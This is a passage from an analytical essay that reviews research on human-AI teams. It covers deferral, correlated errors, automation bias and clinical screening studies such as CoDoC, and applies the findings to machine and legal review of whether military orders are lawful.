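With independent noise, the wrong weights hardly matter. At ρ = 0.5 they make the team worse than the AI alone. (The small rise in the middle column at ρ = 0.8 comes from giving the human a negative weight. The human's score is then mainly useful for estimating the noise that both share, so the best rule subtracts part of it. It is hard to imagine a commander treating a lawyer's suspicion as evidence that an order is lawful.)

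Teams also lose information when members share only their conclusions. Suppose two independent judges are each 75% accurate on both lawful and unlawful orders, and the team refuses an order if either objects. The team catches 94% of unlawful orders but also blocks 44% of lawful ones, so on an equal mix it is still 75% accurate. Jones notes that requiring both to object gives the same accuracy. If the judges are 90% and 80% accurate, either rule gives 85%, worse than the better judge alone. Refusing when either objects may still make sense if carrying out an unlawful order is much worse than blocking a lawful one, but the team could do better if the judges shared how strong the evidence is.

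Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that complementarity becomes impossible once the correlation between two judges' errors passes a threshold. This contradicts the pooling formula, under which equal judges always gain unless their noise is identical. The paper's formula for the best team also gives about 96% accuracy for two independent judges who are each 75% accurate, but the true optimum is 83%, and even perfect routing would reach only 94%. The threshold is therefore not a safe guide to when a team can succeed.

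### Correcting each other's errors

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what a team must do with its disagreements, whatever method it uses to settle them. They define two conditions:

- Human Correction: when the final decision follows the human against the AI, the human is right more than half the time.
- Algorithmic Correction: when the final decision follows the AI against the human, the AI is right more than half the time.

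If the team always accepts an answer on which both members agree, it achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. The earlier example with five shared errors shows why. Suppose the team follows the human on 6 of the 20 disagreements, and the human is right on 4 of those. This adds four cases to the AI's 90 and subtracts two, for a total of 92. On the other 14 disagreements, the team follows the AI, which is right on 13. This adds 13 cases to the human's 80 and subtracts one, which again makes 92.

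If the AI is more accurate than the human, a team that beats the AI also beats the human, so only Human Correction needs checking. A deferral system takes each final decision from either the human or the AI, so when they agree, it gives their shared answer. The system therefore beats the AI if the human is right in more than half of the deferred cases where the two would disagree.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of clinical data. In each, clinicians made their own diagnosis, saw one from an AI (often simulated), and then made a final decision. The AI only gave advice, so the clinicians settled every disagreement themselves. The last two columns below, calculated from the published counts, show how many disagreements they settled correctly and how many the better member alone would have got right.

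| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Disagreements settled correctly | Better member's record on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 55% | 68% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% | 68% |
| Bowel lesions (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 52% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 58% | 55% |
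| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 69% | 58% |

Only the last three teams beat both members. On knee MRIs, the radiologists reached 77% accuracy because they settled disagreements with the AI no better than a coin toss would have. Overlapping errors don't explain the failure. The radiologist and the AI were both wrong on 83 of 1,548 readings (5%), about what independent errors would produce, so choosing the correct answer every time they disagreed would have reached 95%.

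The large gain on spinal X-rays is less certain than it looks. It comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, and the orthopaedists changed some answers on which they and the AI had agreed, correcting 10 of the 14 shared errors and spoiling 16 of the 177 shared correct answers. The AI had also given the wrong answer in the 10 corrected cases, so a second look at the image may have helped more than the AI did.

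### The dominance trap

In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all three successes it was less accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people try less hard to correct it, so the team misses the cases where the human knows better.

In the four failures, however, clinicians kept their own diagnosis in 68% to 87% of their disagreements with the AI, and they were right in only 39% to 49% of those cases. They overruled the AI too often and judged poorly when to do it. The radiologists reading knee MRIs, for example, overruled it correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

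Arithmetic explains at least part of the pattern. A more accurate AI is right in more of the disagreements, so a clinician has to be more selective about overruling it. On bleeding risk, the AI was right in 68% of disagreements and clinicians settled only 52% correctly, so the team had to be less accurate than the AI alone. The seven datasets also cover different tasks and different people, so showing that a stronger AI makes people worse at correcting it would take an experiment that varied only the AI's accuracy.

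### No free lunch

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that a team cannot count on avoiding these problems by trusting whoever is more confident, even if both members are calibrated. Being calibrated means, for example, that of the cases a member gives a 75% probability of being positive, 75% are positive.

This invented example has 32 orders and a calibrated machine and lawyer:

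| Number of orders | Machine's probability that they are unlawful | Lawyer's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 20% | unlawful |
| 1 | 75% | 0% | lawful |
| 12 | 0% | 20% | lawful |
| 3 | 20% | 75% | unlawful |
| 1 | 0% | 75% | lawful |
| 12 | 20% | 0% | lawful |

If the machine refuses every order it thinks is more likely unlawful than lawful, it is right on 28 of the 32 orders, and so is the lawyer. A team that follows its more confident member is right on only 26. On the three orders in the first row, the lawyer is 80% sure they are lawful and the machine is 75% sure they are not, so the team follows the lawyer, who is wrong. In the fourth row the roles are reversed, and the team follows the machine, which is wrong. The team therefore lets through all six unlawful orders. Averaging the two probabilities that an order is unlawful gives the same result, because the average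 of 75% and 20% is 47.5%, which is below 50%.

Someone with records of both members' past judgements would notice that an order is always unlawful when one member gives a probability of 75% and the other gives 20%. A rule based on that pattern would get all 32 right here. But in another setting the same pair of probabilities might usually mean a lawful order, and the rule would usually be wrong.

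Peng and colleagues proved that any fixed rule for turning the members' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer has this problem, unless it essentially always follows the same member. For any rule that sometimes follows one member and sometimes another, they can construct a set of cases on which the rule is less accurate than every member. Selective prediction with a fixed cut-off is such a rule, so it isn't guaranteed to beat even the worse member.

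The theorem's one exception is a team in which one member decides every case unless the other is completely certain and overrules. A calibrated judge who says 100% is always right, whatever the other member believes. A probability of 95% isn't enough, because it is an average over many cases, and the judge may be right much less often when the other member disagrees. This arrangement resembles a duty to refuse only patently illegal orders. In practice, though, lawyers and machines are sometimes wrong even at 100% confidence, so the guarantee would not strictly apply.

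Ideal pooling doesn't contradict the theorem, because its weights depend on ρ, and a team can learn ρ only from cases that both members have judged. Learning to defer also uses such cases, and Peng and colleagues cite it as a way to get the missing information. Independent errors would help too, as they do when a jury takes a majority vote, but nobody can guarantee that a human and an AI err independently. The theorem also covers only accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If loss is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, a team that averages its members' probabilities never does worse than its worst member.

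### Counting the same evidence twice

People who combine an AI's opinion with their own often double-count the evidence both opinions rely on. Suppose a commander thinks an order is 20% likely to be unlawful, then reads a surveillance report that is four times as likely to exist if the order is unlawful as if it is lawful. This raises the probability to 50%. An AI then warns about the order, but only because it has read the same report, so the probability should stay at 50%. A commander who treats the warning as separate evidence of the same strength raises it to 80%.

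Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model it with a human and an AI who estimate a quantity from a common pool of evidence. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. The human knows how reliable each estimate is but treats them as independent. The pair's expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λa/T², with T = p + h + a,

where h and a measure the information in the human's and the AI's evidence, and p measures what everyone knew beforehand. (Information here means one divided by the variance.) The first term is the error the pair would have if the evidence really were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The human alone has an error of 1/(p + h), and the AI alone has 1/(p + a).

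If p and h are both 1, the pair beats both members only when the AI's information falls within these limits:

| Overlap | Weakest AI that helps | Strongest AI the pair still beats |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any | 2.6 |
| 50% | any | 1.4 |
| 67% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 75% or more | none | none |

At 67% overlap, an AI with less than 0.7 times as much information as the human makes the human worse, because the little it adds doesn't make up for counting the shared information twice. An AI with more than 1.1 times as much does better alone than with the human. The pair gains most when its members are about equally good. With 50% overlap, the pair's error is 0.06 below the better member's if the AI has as much information as the human, but less than 0.01 below it if the AI has 1.4 times as much.

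If the human allowed correctly for the overlap, the pair would never do worse than either the human or the AI alone. In the model, then, the only reason to leave the human out is that people fail to do this. Amin and colleagues assume that people never learn to do it and that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves, and they present no data of their own. Their thresholds also apply to errors in estimating a quantity, so they don't translate directly into the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions about orders.

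They suggest training AI systems to predict what humans miss and designing interfaces that separate new evidence from evidence the human already has. A referral to a legal adviser, for example, could list the facts the machine relied on and mark those missing from the adviser's file. If it gave only an 85% probability that an order is unlawful, the adviser would have to guess how much of that estimate was based on documents they already had.

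## What experiments show about human-AI teams

In most experiments on human-AI teams, a machine gives advice and a person decides. These teams usually do better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. The few experiments in which the machine chooses which cases to hand to the person have had better results, though seldom under realistic conditions.

### The average team

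Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments included several versions of the task or the AI, so the 74 papers yielded 370 comparisons.

They used Hedges' g to put very different tasks on one scale. This measure is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

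Teams did better than people working alone, with an average g of 0.64. Compared with whichever member was better, they did worse:

| Comparisons | Number | Team against its better member (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI stronger than the human | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human stronger than the AI | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
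| Creation tasks, such as writing | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Answers in several categories | 180 | +0.11 | −0.17 to +0.39 |

Results varied widely around the averages. In 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the team beat both the human alone and the AI alone. The relative strength of the human and the AI explains some of this variation, and the effect runs in the same direction as in the clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

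Deciding whether an order is lawful is a yes-or-no task, so the low figure for such tasks is some reason for concern. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each of these splits separately, so their results don't show whether yes-or-no tasks went badly because of their format or because the AI happened to be the stronger member in most of them. Other features that researchers had expected to matter, including whether the AI explained its answer or displayed its confidence, made no significant difference.

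One of the 74 papers shows how much can depend on the task. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave 225 participants one of three classification tasks, with 30 items each. The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues compare the results on two of the tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
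|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the people and the AI had made errors independently, perfect routing would have reached 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The bird team came close to 95%. The review team would have done better by never overruling the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. The people judging reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

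The researchers also told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 73% of the 30 items, a third of which came from groups on which it did much worse. An officer who knows only a machine's overall accuracy on legal questions could be misled in the same way if the machine gets the difficult orders wrong.

The experiments all predate July 2023, and AI has become much stronger since. If the pattern in the table holds, giving a person the final say now makes results worse than the AI's own on more tasks than it did then. But the average g rose from −0.56 for papers from 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments in which teams can succeed.

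A more basic objection is that average accuracy is the wrong measure when some errors are disastrous. In comments on an early draft, which appear in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, an anonymous referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they worry about rare, serious errors, which an average can hide. The published paper accepts that a person who prevents such errors may be worth having even if average accuracy falls.

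The objection matters for military orders. Suppose a machine makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 orders, carrying out five unlawful ones and refusing five lawful ones. With the illustrative weights used earlier (10 for carrying out an unlawful order and 1 for a wrongful refusal), its mistakes have a weighted total of 55. A team that wrongly refuses 30 of the same orders and makes no other mistakes has a total of only 30, although it is wrong three times as often.

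### People who never learn the answer

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to become good teammates. They went back to all 74 papers and recorded how each study was set up. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out whether they or the AI had been right. Participants learned the correct answers as they went along in only 10 of the 74 studies.

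The researchers then compared studies with and without this feedback, using a statistical model that also allows for publication bias. The table gives their estimates of g against the better member, with 95% intervals:

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

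Explanations were associated with worse results when people had no feedback and with better results when they did. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that an explanation helps mainly when people can check it against the correct answer. People who never see the correct answer may simply find an explanation persuasive, but feedback can teach them to distrust a kind of explanation that the AI has given for several wrong answers.

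This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Both intervals for studies with feedback include zero, so even those teams may not have beaten their better member. Only four of the ten feedback studies showed people explanations. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so something else may explain the better results in studies with feedback. Berger and colleagues say that only experiments that vary feedback directly can settle the question.

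Feedback also has to be prompt and accurate to be useful. Feedback on legal judgements would have to come mostly from test orders, because courts rule late or not at all.

### The one deferral experiment in the meta-analysis

The average loss should not be applied to deferral, because in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Of the 370 comparisons, Berger and colleagues coded 236 as ones where people saw the AI's output while deciding, and another 114 as ones where people made their own decision first and then revised it.

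Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between the human and the AI in advance, and only one of those tested deferral. In another, physical therapists gave feedback on the features an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. The AI was 93% accurate with this feedback and 87% accurate without it, while therapists alone were 75% accurate. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results were slightly worse than what people wrote unaided. The three experiments contributed four comparisons, with an average g of +0.22. The interval, from −0.42 to +0.87, is far too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

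Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) ran the deferral experiment, which they report in *Human-AI Collaboration*. They used photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears and boats, distorted to make them harder to recognise. Their system was essentially the simple one that Mozannar and colleagues recommend as a starting point. One neural network classified the photographs, and a second, trained on crowdworkers' past answers, predicted when a person would be right.

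The researchers then recruited people online to classify 20 photographs each, and the final analysis included 196 of them. One group received photographs that they knew an AI had deferred. A second group received deferred photographs without knowing it, and a control group received photographs drawn at random from the whole test set. No participants saw the AI's answers.

| | All photographs | Deferred photographs |
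|---|---|---|
| People | 67.1% | 84.5% |
| AI | 75.8% | 60% |
| Team | 80.0% | |

These figures imply that the system deferred to people on about 17% of the photographs. On those, people were about 24 percentage points more accurate than the AI, although they were nearly nine points less accurate overall. Vaccaro and colleagues give the team's accuracy as 84%, but that is the people's accuracy on the deferred photographs alone. The team was about four points more accurate than the AI, half the gain calculated from 84%.

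People answered live in this experiment, and those in the first group knew about the deferral. The group that didn't know scored 83.7%, which was not measurably different. Hemmer and colleagues also found that people who received deferred photographs were more satisfied and more confident in their ability, and they argue that this confidence partly explains the higher accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the system picked photographs that people find easy, and that people feel more confident when a task is easy. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the control group had different photographs.

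### Who should choose the cases

A person can also decide which cases to keep and which to hand to the machine. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared this with letting the machine decide. The study used 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, with ten possible labels for each. The AI was a standard image-recognition network, and 449 crowdworkers took part.

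| Who chooses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody: people classify everything | 71.7% |
| People, who may hand photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| Nobody: the AI classifies everything | 77.0% |
| The AI, which may hand photographs to people | 87.0% |

The AI handed over every photograph on which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is Chow's rule with the average person's error rate as the penalty for a rejection. Strictly, it is selective prediction, because the rule did not account for which photographs people find hard. Perfect routing would have reached 89.9% accuracy, and the rule still captured about three-quarters of the possible gain. Only three of the 146 people paired with the AI brought accuracy below what the AI achieved alone.

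However, the 87.0% comes from a simulation. The 146 people classified all 100 photographs without the AI, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the AI would have used. In real use, people would see only the photographs that were difficult for the AI, and nobody in this experiment classified a set like that.

People who could hand photographs to the AI in real time made a small gain over working alone, but it was within the range of chance. To find out why, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 453 people rated their certainty about each answer from 1 to 4. One group chose freely which photographs to hand over. A second group received advice to keep a photograph only if they were fully certain. For a third group, the software applied that rule automatically.

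Advice and enforcement both raised the share of photographs that went to the AI from 13% to about 34%. Accuracy rose much less, from 74.8% to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with enforcement, which is no better than the AI alone. People were willing to use the AI and followed the rule, but they were poor judges of which photographs they would get wrong. They were more certain when they were more accurate on easier photographs, but their certainty had almost no relation to accuracy on the 41 photographs that fewer than 70% of people could identify, and they handed those over more or less at random.

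This matters for an armed force that wants commanders to consult a machine, or a lawyer, whenever they feel unsure about an order, because a commander who doesn't realise that an order raises a difficult legal question won't ask. It is not known whether officers are as bad at recognising hard legal questions as crowdworkers are at recognising hard photographs, but if they are, routine training would not necessarily fix this. Fügener and colleagues cite research in which trained experts were sometimes worse than novices at knowing what they knew.

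Fügener and colleagues also ran the kind of test that Berger and colleagues call for, except that people chose which photographs to hand over to the AI instead of receiving its advice. Half of the 289 crowdworkers saw the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's answer after each photograph. This feedback made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 54.4% with it and 53.4% without, and people handed over about 12% of the photographs either way. The result fits Berger and colleagues' finding that feedback has no clear effect without explanations. It is not a strong test, though, because these participants were far less accurate than those in the earlier experiments. Fügener and colleagues link the lower accuracy to a general decline in crowdworkers' performance during the pandemic.

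In a final experiment, the researchers reduced the resolution of the photographs, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. People alone scored 48%. Simulated deferral reached about 63% with the best confidence threshold and beat both the AI and people alone at every threshold below 95%. Even at this lower accuracy, the AI's confidence was still a useful indication of when it was wrong.

### Deferral on old medical records

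*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, the best-known medical system of this kind. Most of the team worked at Google or DeepMind. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic AI without changing or retraining it. It uses the AI's confidence score for a scan to decide whether to use the AI's diagnosis or send the scan to clinicians, who diagnose it without AI.

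CoDoC learns its deferral rule from past cases that include the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. For each score, it estimates how much more often the clinicians would be right than the AI. The designer sets how heavily missed cancers count relative to false alarms, and CoDoC defers to the clinicians wherever the weighted comparison favours them. Because few past cases have any particular score, it averages over cases with similar scores, which keeps the rule from fitting chance patterns in the data. CoDoC can learn from fairly few cancers because the score is the rule's only input. For British breast screening, the researchers fitted the rule to 12,169 cases, 243 of them cancers, and used about 48,600 more to choose its settings.

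The CoDoC study used records of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each scan, and a third may settle disagreements. The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of women. It lists CoDoC twice for each kind of reading, once set to favour finding cancers and once to favour avoiding false alarms.

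| Who decides | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 260 | 1,830 |
| AI alone | 269 | 1,550 |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 280 | 990 |
| CoDoC and first reader, more cancers | 301 | 2,090 |
| CoDoC and first reader, fewer false alarms | 267 | 890 |
| CoDoC and two readers, more cancers | 294 | 1,250 |
| CoDoC and two readers, fewer false alarms | 283 | 790 |

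The last row is the most impressive. CoDoC with two readers found about as many cancers as two readers without it, had about 200 fewer false alarms, and needed roughly a third of the human reading. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in false alarms as 25%, but its table implies about 20%. The setting that finds 14 more cancers than two readers also causes about 250 more false alarms, which may or may not be worthwhile.

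Some of the claims deserve caution. Dvijotham and colleagues describe CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than the standard two readers, at 15% of one reader's workload. In that setting, it had about 100 fewer false alarms but found about 13 fewer cancers. Their statistical test for "no worse" allowed a difference of five percentage points, or about 21 more missed cancers in this group of women. If a force used the same margin for unlawful orders, it could call a system "no worse" than its lawyers even if the system let through five more of every hundred.

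All the human decisions came from records made years before CoDoC existed. The readers saw the ordinary mix of scans, of which fewer than one in 60 showed a cancer that doctors later confirmed. Readers who received only deferred scans would see a different mix, and might become more suspicious or more careless. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as "hypothetical".

CoDoC also worked with a different AI on American mammograms. It detected cancer at the same rate as a single radiologist and correctly cleared 90.9% of women without cancer, compared with the radiologist's 84.5%. But the test data contained only about 30 cancers, so the detection rate could easily be several points off.

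Results were more mixed when Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. With three of them, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5–15% without missing significantly more cases. With the other two, the researchers calculated that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. These two systems and the clinicians may well have made different mistakes, but the score did not show clearly enough which to trust.

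### AI as an extra reader

Screening programmes can also use AI after people have decided. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) studied a commercial system that flagged cases in live breast screening as an extra reader alongside the standard two. People still read every scan, so the system can catch cancers they overlooked but doesn't reduce their reading. A military equivalent would check orders that a lawyer had already approved and flag any that still looked unlawful. It would add protection without reducing the lawyer's workload, and its false alarms would create more work.

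In live screening, it can also take a long time to find out who was right. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* includes a study of old records from five British screening services, in which 2,001 of 115,973 women turned out to have cancer. The original screening found 876 of these cancers, another 336 came to light between screenings, and 789 were found at the next one. A programme that judged its AI by what readers found on the day would therefore leave more than half of the cancers out of its assessment.

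### Conditions the successful teams share

In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment and Fügener and colleagues' simulation, teams in which the AI deferred some cases to people did better than either the AI or the people alone, even though the AI was stronger than the people. When the AI is stronger and only gives advice, the team usually does worse than the AI alone. People who receive advice have to recognise the AI's mistakes case by case. Deferral removes that task, so people only have to be good at the cases they are given.

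For this to work, the machine's confidence must tend to be lower when it is wrong. The network in Fügener and colleagues' experiment had an average confidence of 76.9% and was right on 77 of the 100 photographs. More importantly, it was less confident on the ones it got wrong. The tuberculosis results show what happens when the score isn't informative enough. A machine that judged orders would need to be less confident about the ones it misjudged, which is a separate requirement from being accurate overall.

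The people also have to be right about many of the cases the machine gets wrong. In Fügener and colleagues' experiment, people working alone correctly classified more than half of the 23 photographs that the AI misclassified. Photographs make this easier because people and neural networks recognise objects in different ways. A lawyer's errors would probably overlap more with a machine's.

In the successful tests of deferral, the reviewers also reached their answers without seeing the machine's, so they could not copy its mistakes or count the same evidence twice. A legal adviser who received a doubtful order would probably want to know why the machine had deferred. But an adviser who reads the machine's reasoning before forming an opinion is partly receiving advice, and the good results for deferral may not apply. One compromise would be to send the facts first and the machine's assessment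 only after the adviser has recorded a provisional answer.

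## When deferral made results worse

Most reported gains from deferral depend on the assumption that people decide deferred cases just as they would have if no machine were involved. Researchers need this assumption whenever they calculate a team's accuracy from answers that people gave without the system. The 87% accuracy in Fügener and colleagues' simulation and CoDoC's results on breast screening both depend on it.

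The gain from deferral can shrink quickly if knowing that a case was deferred makes people less accurate. A team's gain over the machine alone is the share of cases deferred multiplied by how much more accurate people are than the machine on those cases. Suppose a system defers 20% of its cases, and people are right on 75% of those while the machine is right on 60%. The gain is 3 percentage points. If people's accuracy drops by 7 points, to 68%, the gain falls to 1.6 points.

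### "The model defers to you"

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with an online survey of 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The survey covered real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can each cause it, and a patient may have any combination of the three or none. For each patient, the clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for these conditions.

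Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with an AI that scored how likely each condition was. One group of 125 clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the system hid the wrong scores and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, and also hid a few correct ones because a real system would make mistakes. The experiment therefore tests how people react to deferral, not how well a machine chooses what to defer.

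The results for the conditions with wrong or hidden scores were:

| | Correct decisions | Needless treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's wrong score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI's score hidden, with the message | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Needless treatments are measured as the share of patients without a condition who were treated for it, and missed treatments as the share of patients with the condition who were not.

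The gap between the first two rows is the harm from bad advice, and the gap between the first and last rows is the harm from deferral itself. Hiding the wrong scores eliminated the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed ones. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment on which the AI had deferred, about 11 more went without it. The clinicians never saw the bad advice about those conditions, so it can't be the reason. Jabbour and colleagues add that for these patients, failing to treat may be more harmful than treating needlessly.

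The clinicians seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment when they saw the message. The rates in the table imply that d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, fell from about 0.75 to 0.43. If the message had only raised their threshold for treating, needless treatments should have fallen too, but they stayed the same.

If a legal adviser reacted the same way, H would fall from 0.69 to 0.58 while F stayed at about 0.4. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the deferral band would shrink from 6.8–13.5% to 8.2–10.2%. A designer who had measured the adviser's accuracy on ordinary work would set the wider band, and the machine would refer many orders that it should decide itself.

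The evidence for this harm is moderate. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the study was sized to detect a fall of ten points and could easily have missed a real fall of seven. The rise in missed treatments was significant at the 5% level, but the main outcome, chosen in advance, was diagnostic accuracy, which showed similar trends.

The cases without AI always came first, so waning attention could explain some of the decline, although the whole survey took only about 20 minutes. Clinicians may also take more care with real patients than with survey cases.

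Experience with AI appeared to make a large difference. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, the rate of missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%. Among the 78 who had, the rate rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy was the same under deferral as without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that experienced users may understand AI's weaknesses better, but warn that this group also included more men, more older people and more physicians. Being a physician is unlikely to be the explanation. Bad advice lowered physicians' accuracy by 10 points, and they recovered only 2, whereas nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points and recovered 13. The researchers did not test these differences for significance because the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

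### Deferred photographs of the Serengeti

An earlier experiment had found that people did better when they knew about the deferral. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs. An AI had deferred all of them, but the researchers did not mention this. They varied the message that came with each photograph:

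| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer | about 56% |
| The AI deferred, and its answer | about 59% |

The last two figures can be calculated from the published averages. Guessing would have scored 50%. The AI alone would have scored the same, because the researchers chose the photographs so that it was wrong on half of them.

The harm here came from showing people the AI's answer, not from deferral itself. When the AI was right about a photograph, seeing only its answer raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points. When it was wrong, seeing the answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. Bondi and colleagues explain that people already agreed with the AI on about 70% of the photographs it got right, so there were few wrong judgments for its answer to correct. They agreed with it on only 45% of the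 photographs it got wrong, which left more correct judgments for its answer to change. People were also more likely to follow the AI when they were unsure.

This is a problem for any system that defers a case along with its own tentative conclusion. The system defers the cases that are hardest for it, so its conclusions about them are its least reliable.

The experiment also shows how far accuracy on deferred cases can fall below what old records suggest. In the records, individual volunteers were right about 96% of the time and the AI about 97%. Bondi and colleagues calculated that a system deferring 1% of photographs would be more accurate than either. But participants who did not see the AI's answer were right on 66% of the deferred photographs the AI had got right and on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong.

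The AI was right on about 58% of all the photographs it deferred. If the experiment's rates held for all of these photographs, people would be right on about 60%, so deferring to them would barely improve accuracy. The volunteers who produced the records may have had an advantage, because they labelled some photographs in groups of three and could have seen an animal walk out of the frame.

### Why the two results differ

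Jabbour and colleagues attribute the difference to what else people could see when the AI deferred. The wildlife task had one question, so people saw either an answer or a deferral. A clinician might see a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia. The score draws attention to heart failure, which already explains the patient's breathlessness, so the clinician may give pneumonia less thought. Some clinicians may also have read the deferral as a sign that the AI had found nothing.

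Effort may also matter. Bondi and colleagues think that people who saw the deferral message guessed that the photograph was difficult and looked harder, although the researchers did not record how long anyone looked. The clinicians also found the deferred cases slightly harder, rating them 1.27 on average on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI, but they still missed more. Looking harder can reveal a gazelle on the horizon, but it probably helps less when all the evidence is already visible and conflicting.

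The people judging photographs could also save their effort for the ones with a deferral message, because they saw photographs both with and without one. A reviewer who receives only deferred cases has no easier ones to save effort on. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, where each person saw only one kind of photograph, knowing about the deferral made no measurable difference.

Finally, Bondi and colleagues report overall accuracy but don't separate missed animals from false sightings. The message might have made people miss more animals but prevented an even larger number of false sightings, which would still have raised overall accuracy.

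Legal review looks more like the hospital task. An order to strike a building raises several questions, such as whether the building is a lawful target, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the commander has the authority to give the order. A machine might find no problem with the target or the authority but defer on civilian harm. The adviser could then take those two findings as reassurance about civilian harm, much as the clinicians may have done with heart failure and pneumonia. This is another reason to withhold the machine's findings until the adviser has recorded a provisional answer.

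### What the message should say

Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent misunderstanding by requiring clinicians in the deferral group to identify what a deferral meant before they could continue. The correct answer was that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that clinicians should make their own assessment. The other two options were that the AI believed the patient had the condition and that it believed the patient did not. Missed treatments still rose, so either a single question before the task is not enough to prevent misunderstanding, or misunderstanding was not the main cause of the increase.

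A neutral message also leaves out how much more likely a deferred order is to be unlawful, which a reviewer ought to know. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 orders (2%) are unlawful, but of the 134 orders the machine defers, ten (about 7.5%) are unlawful.

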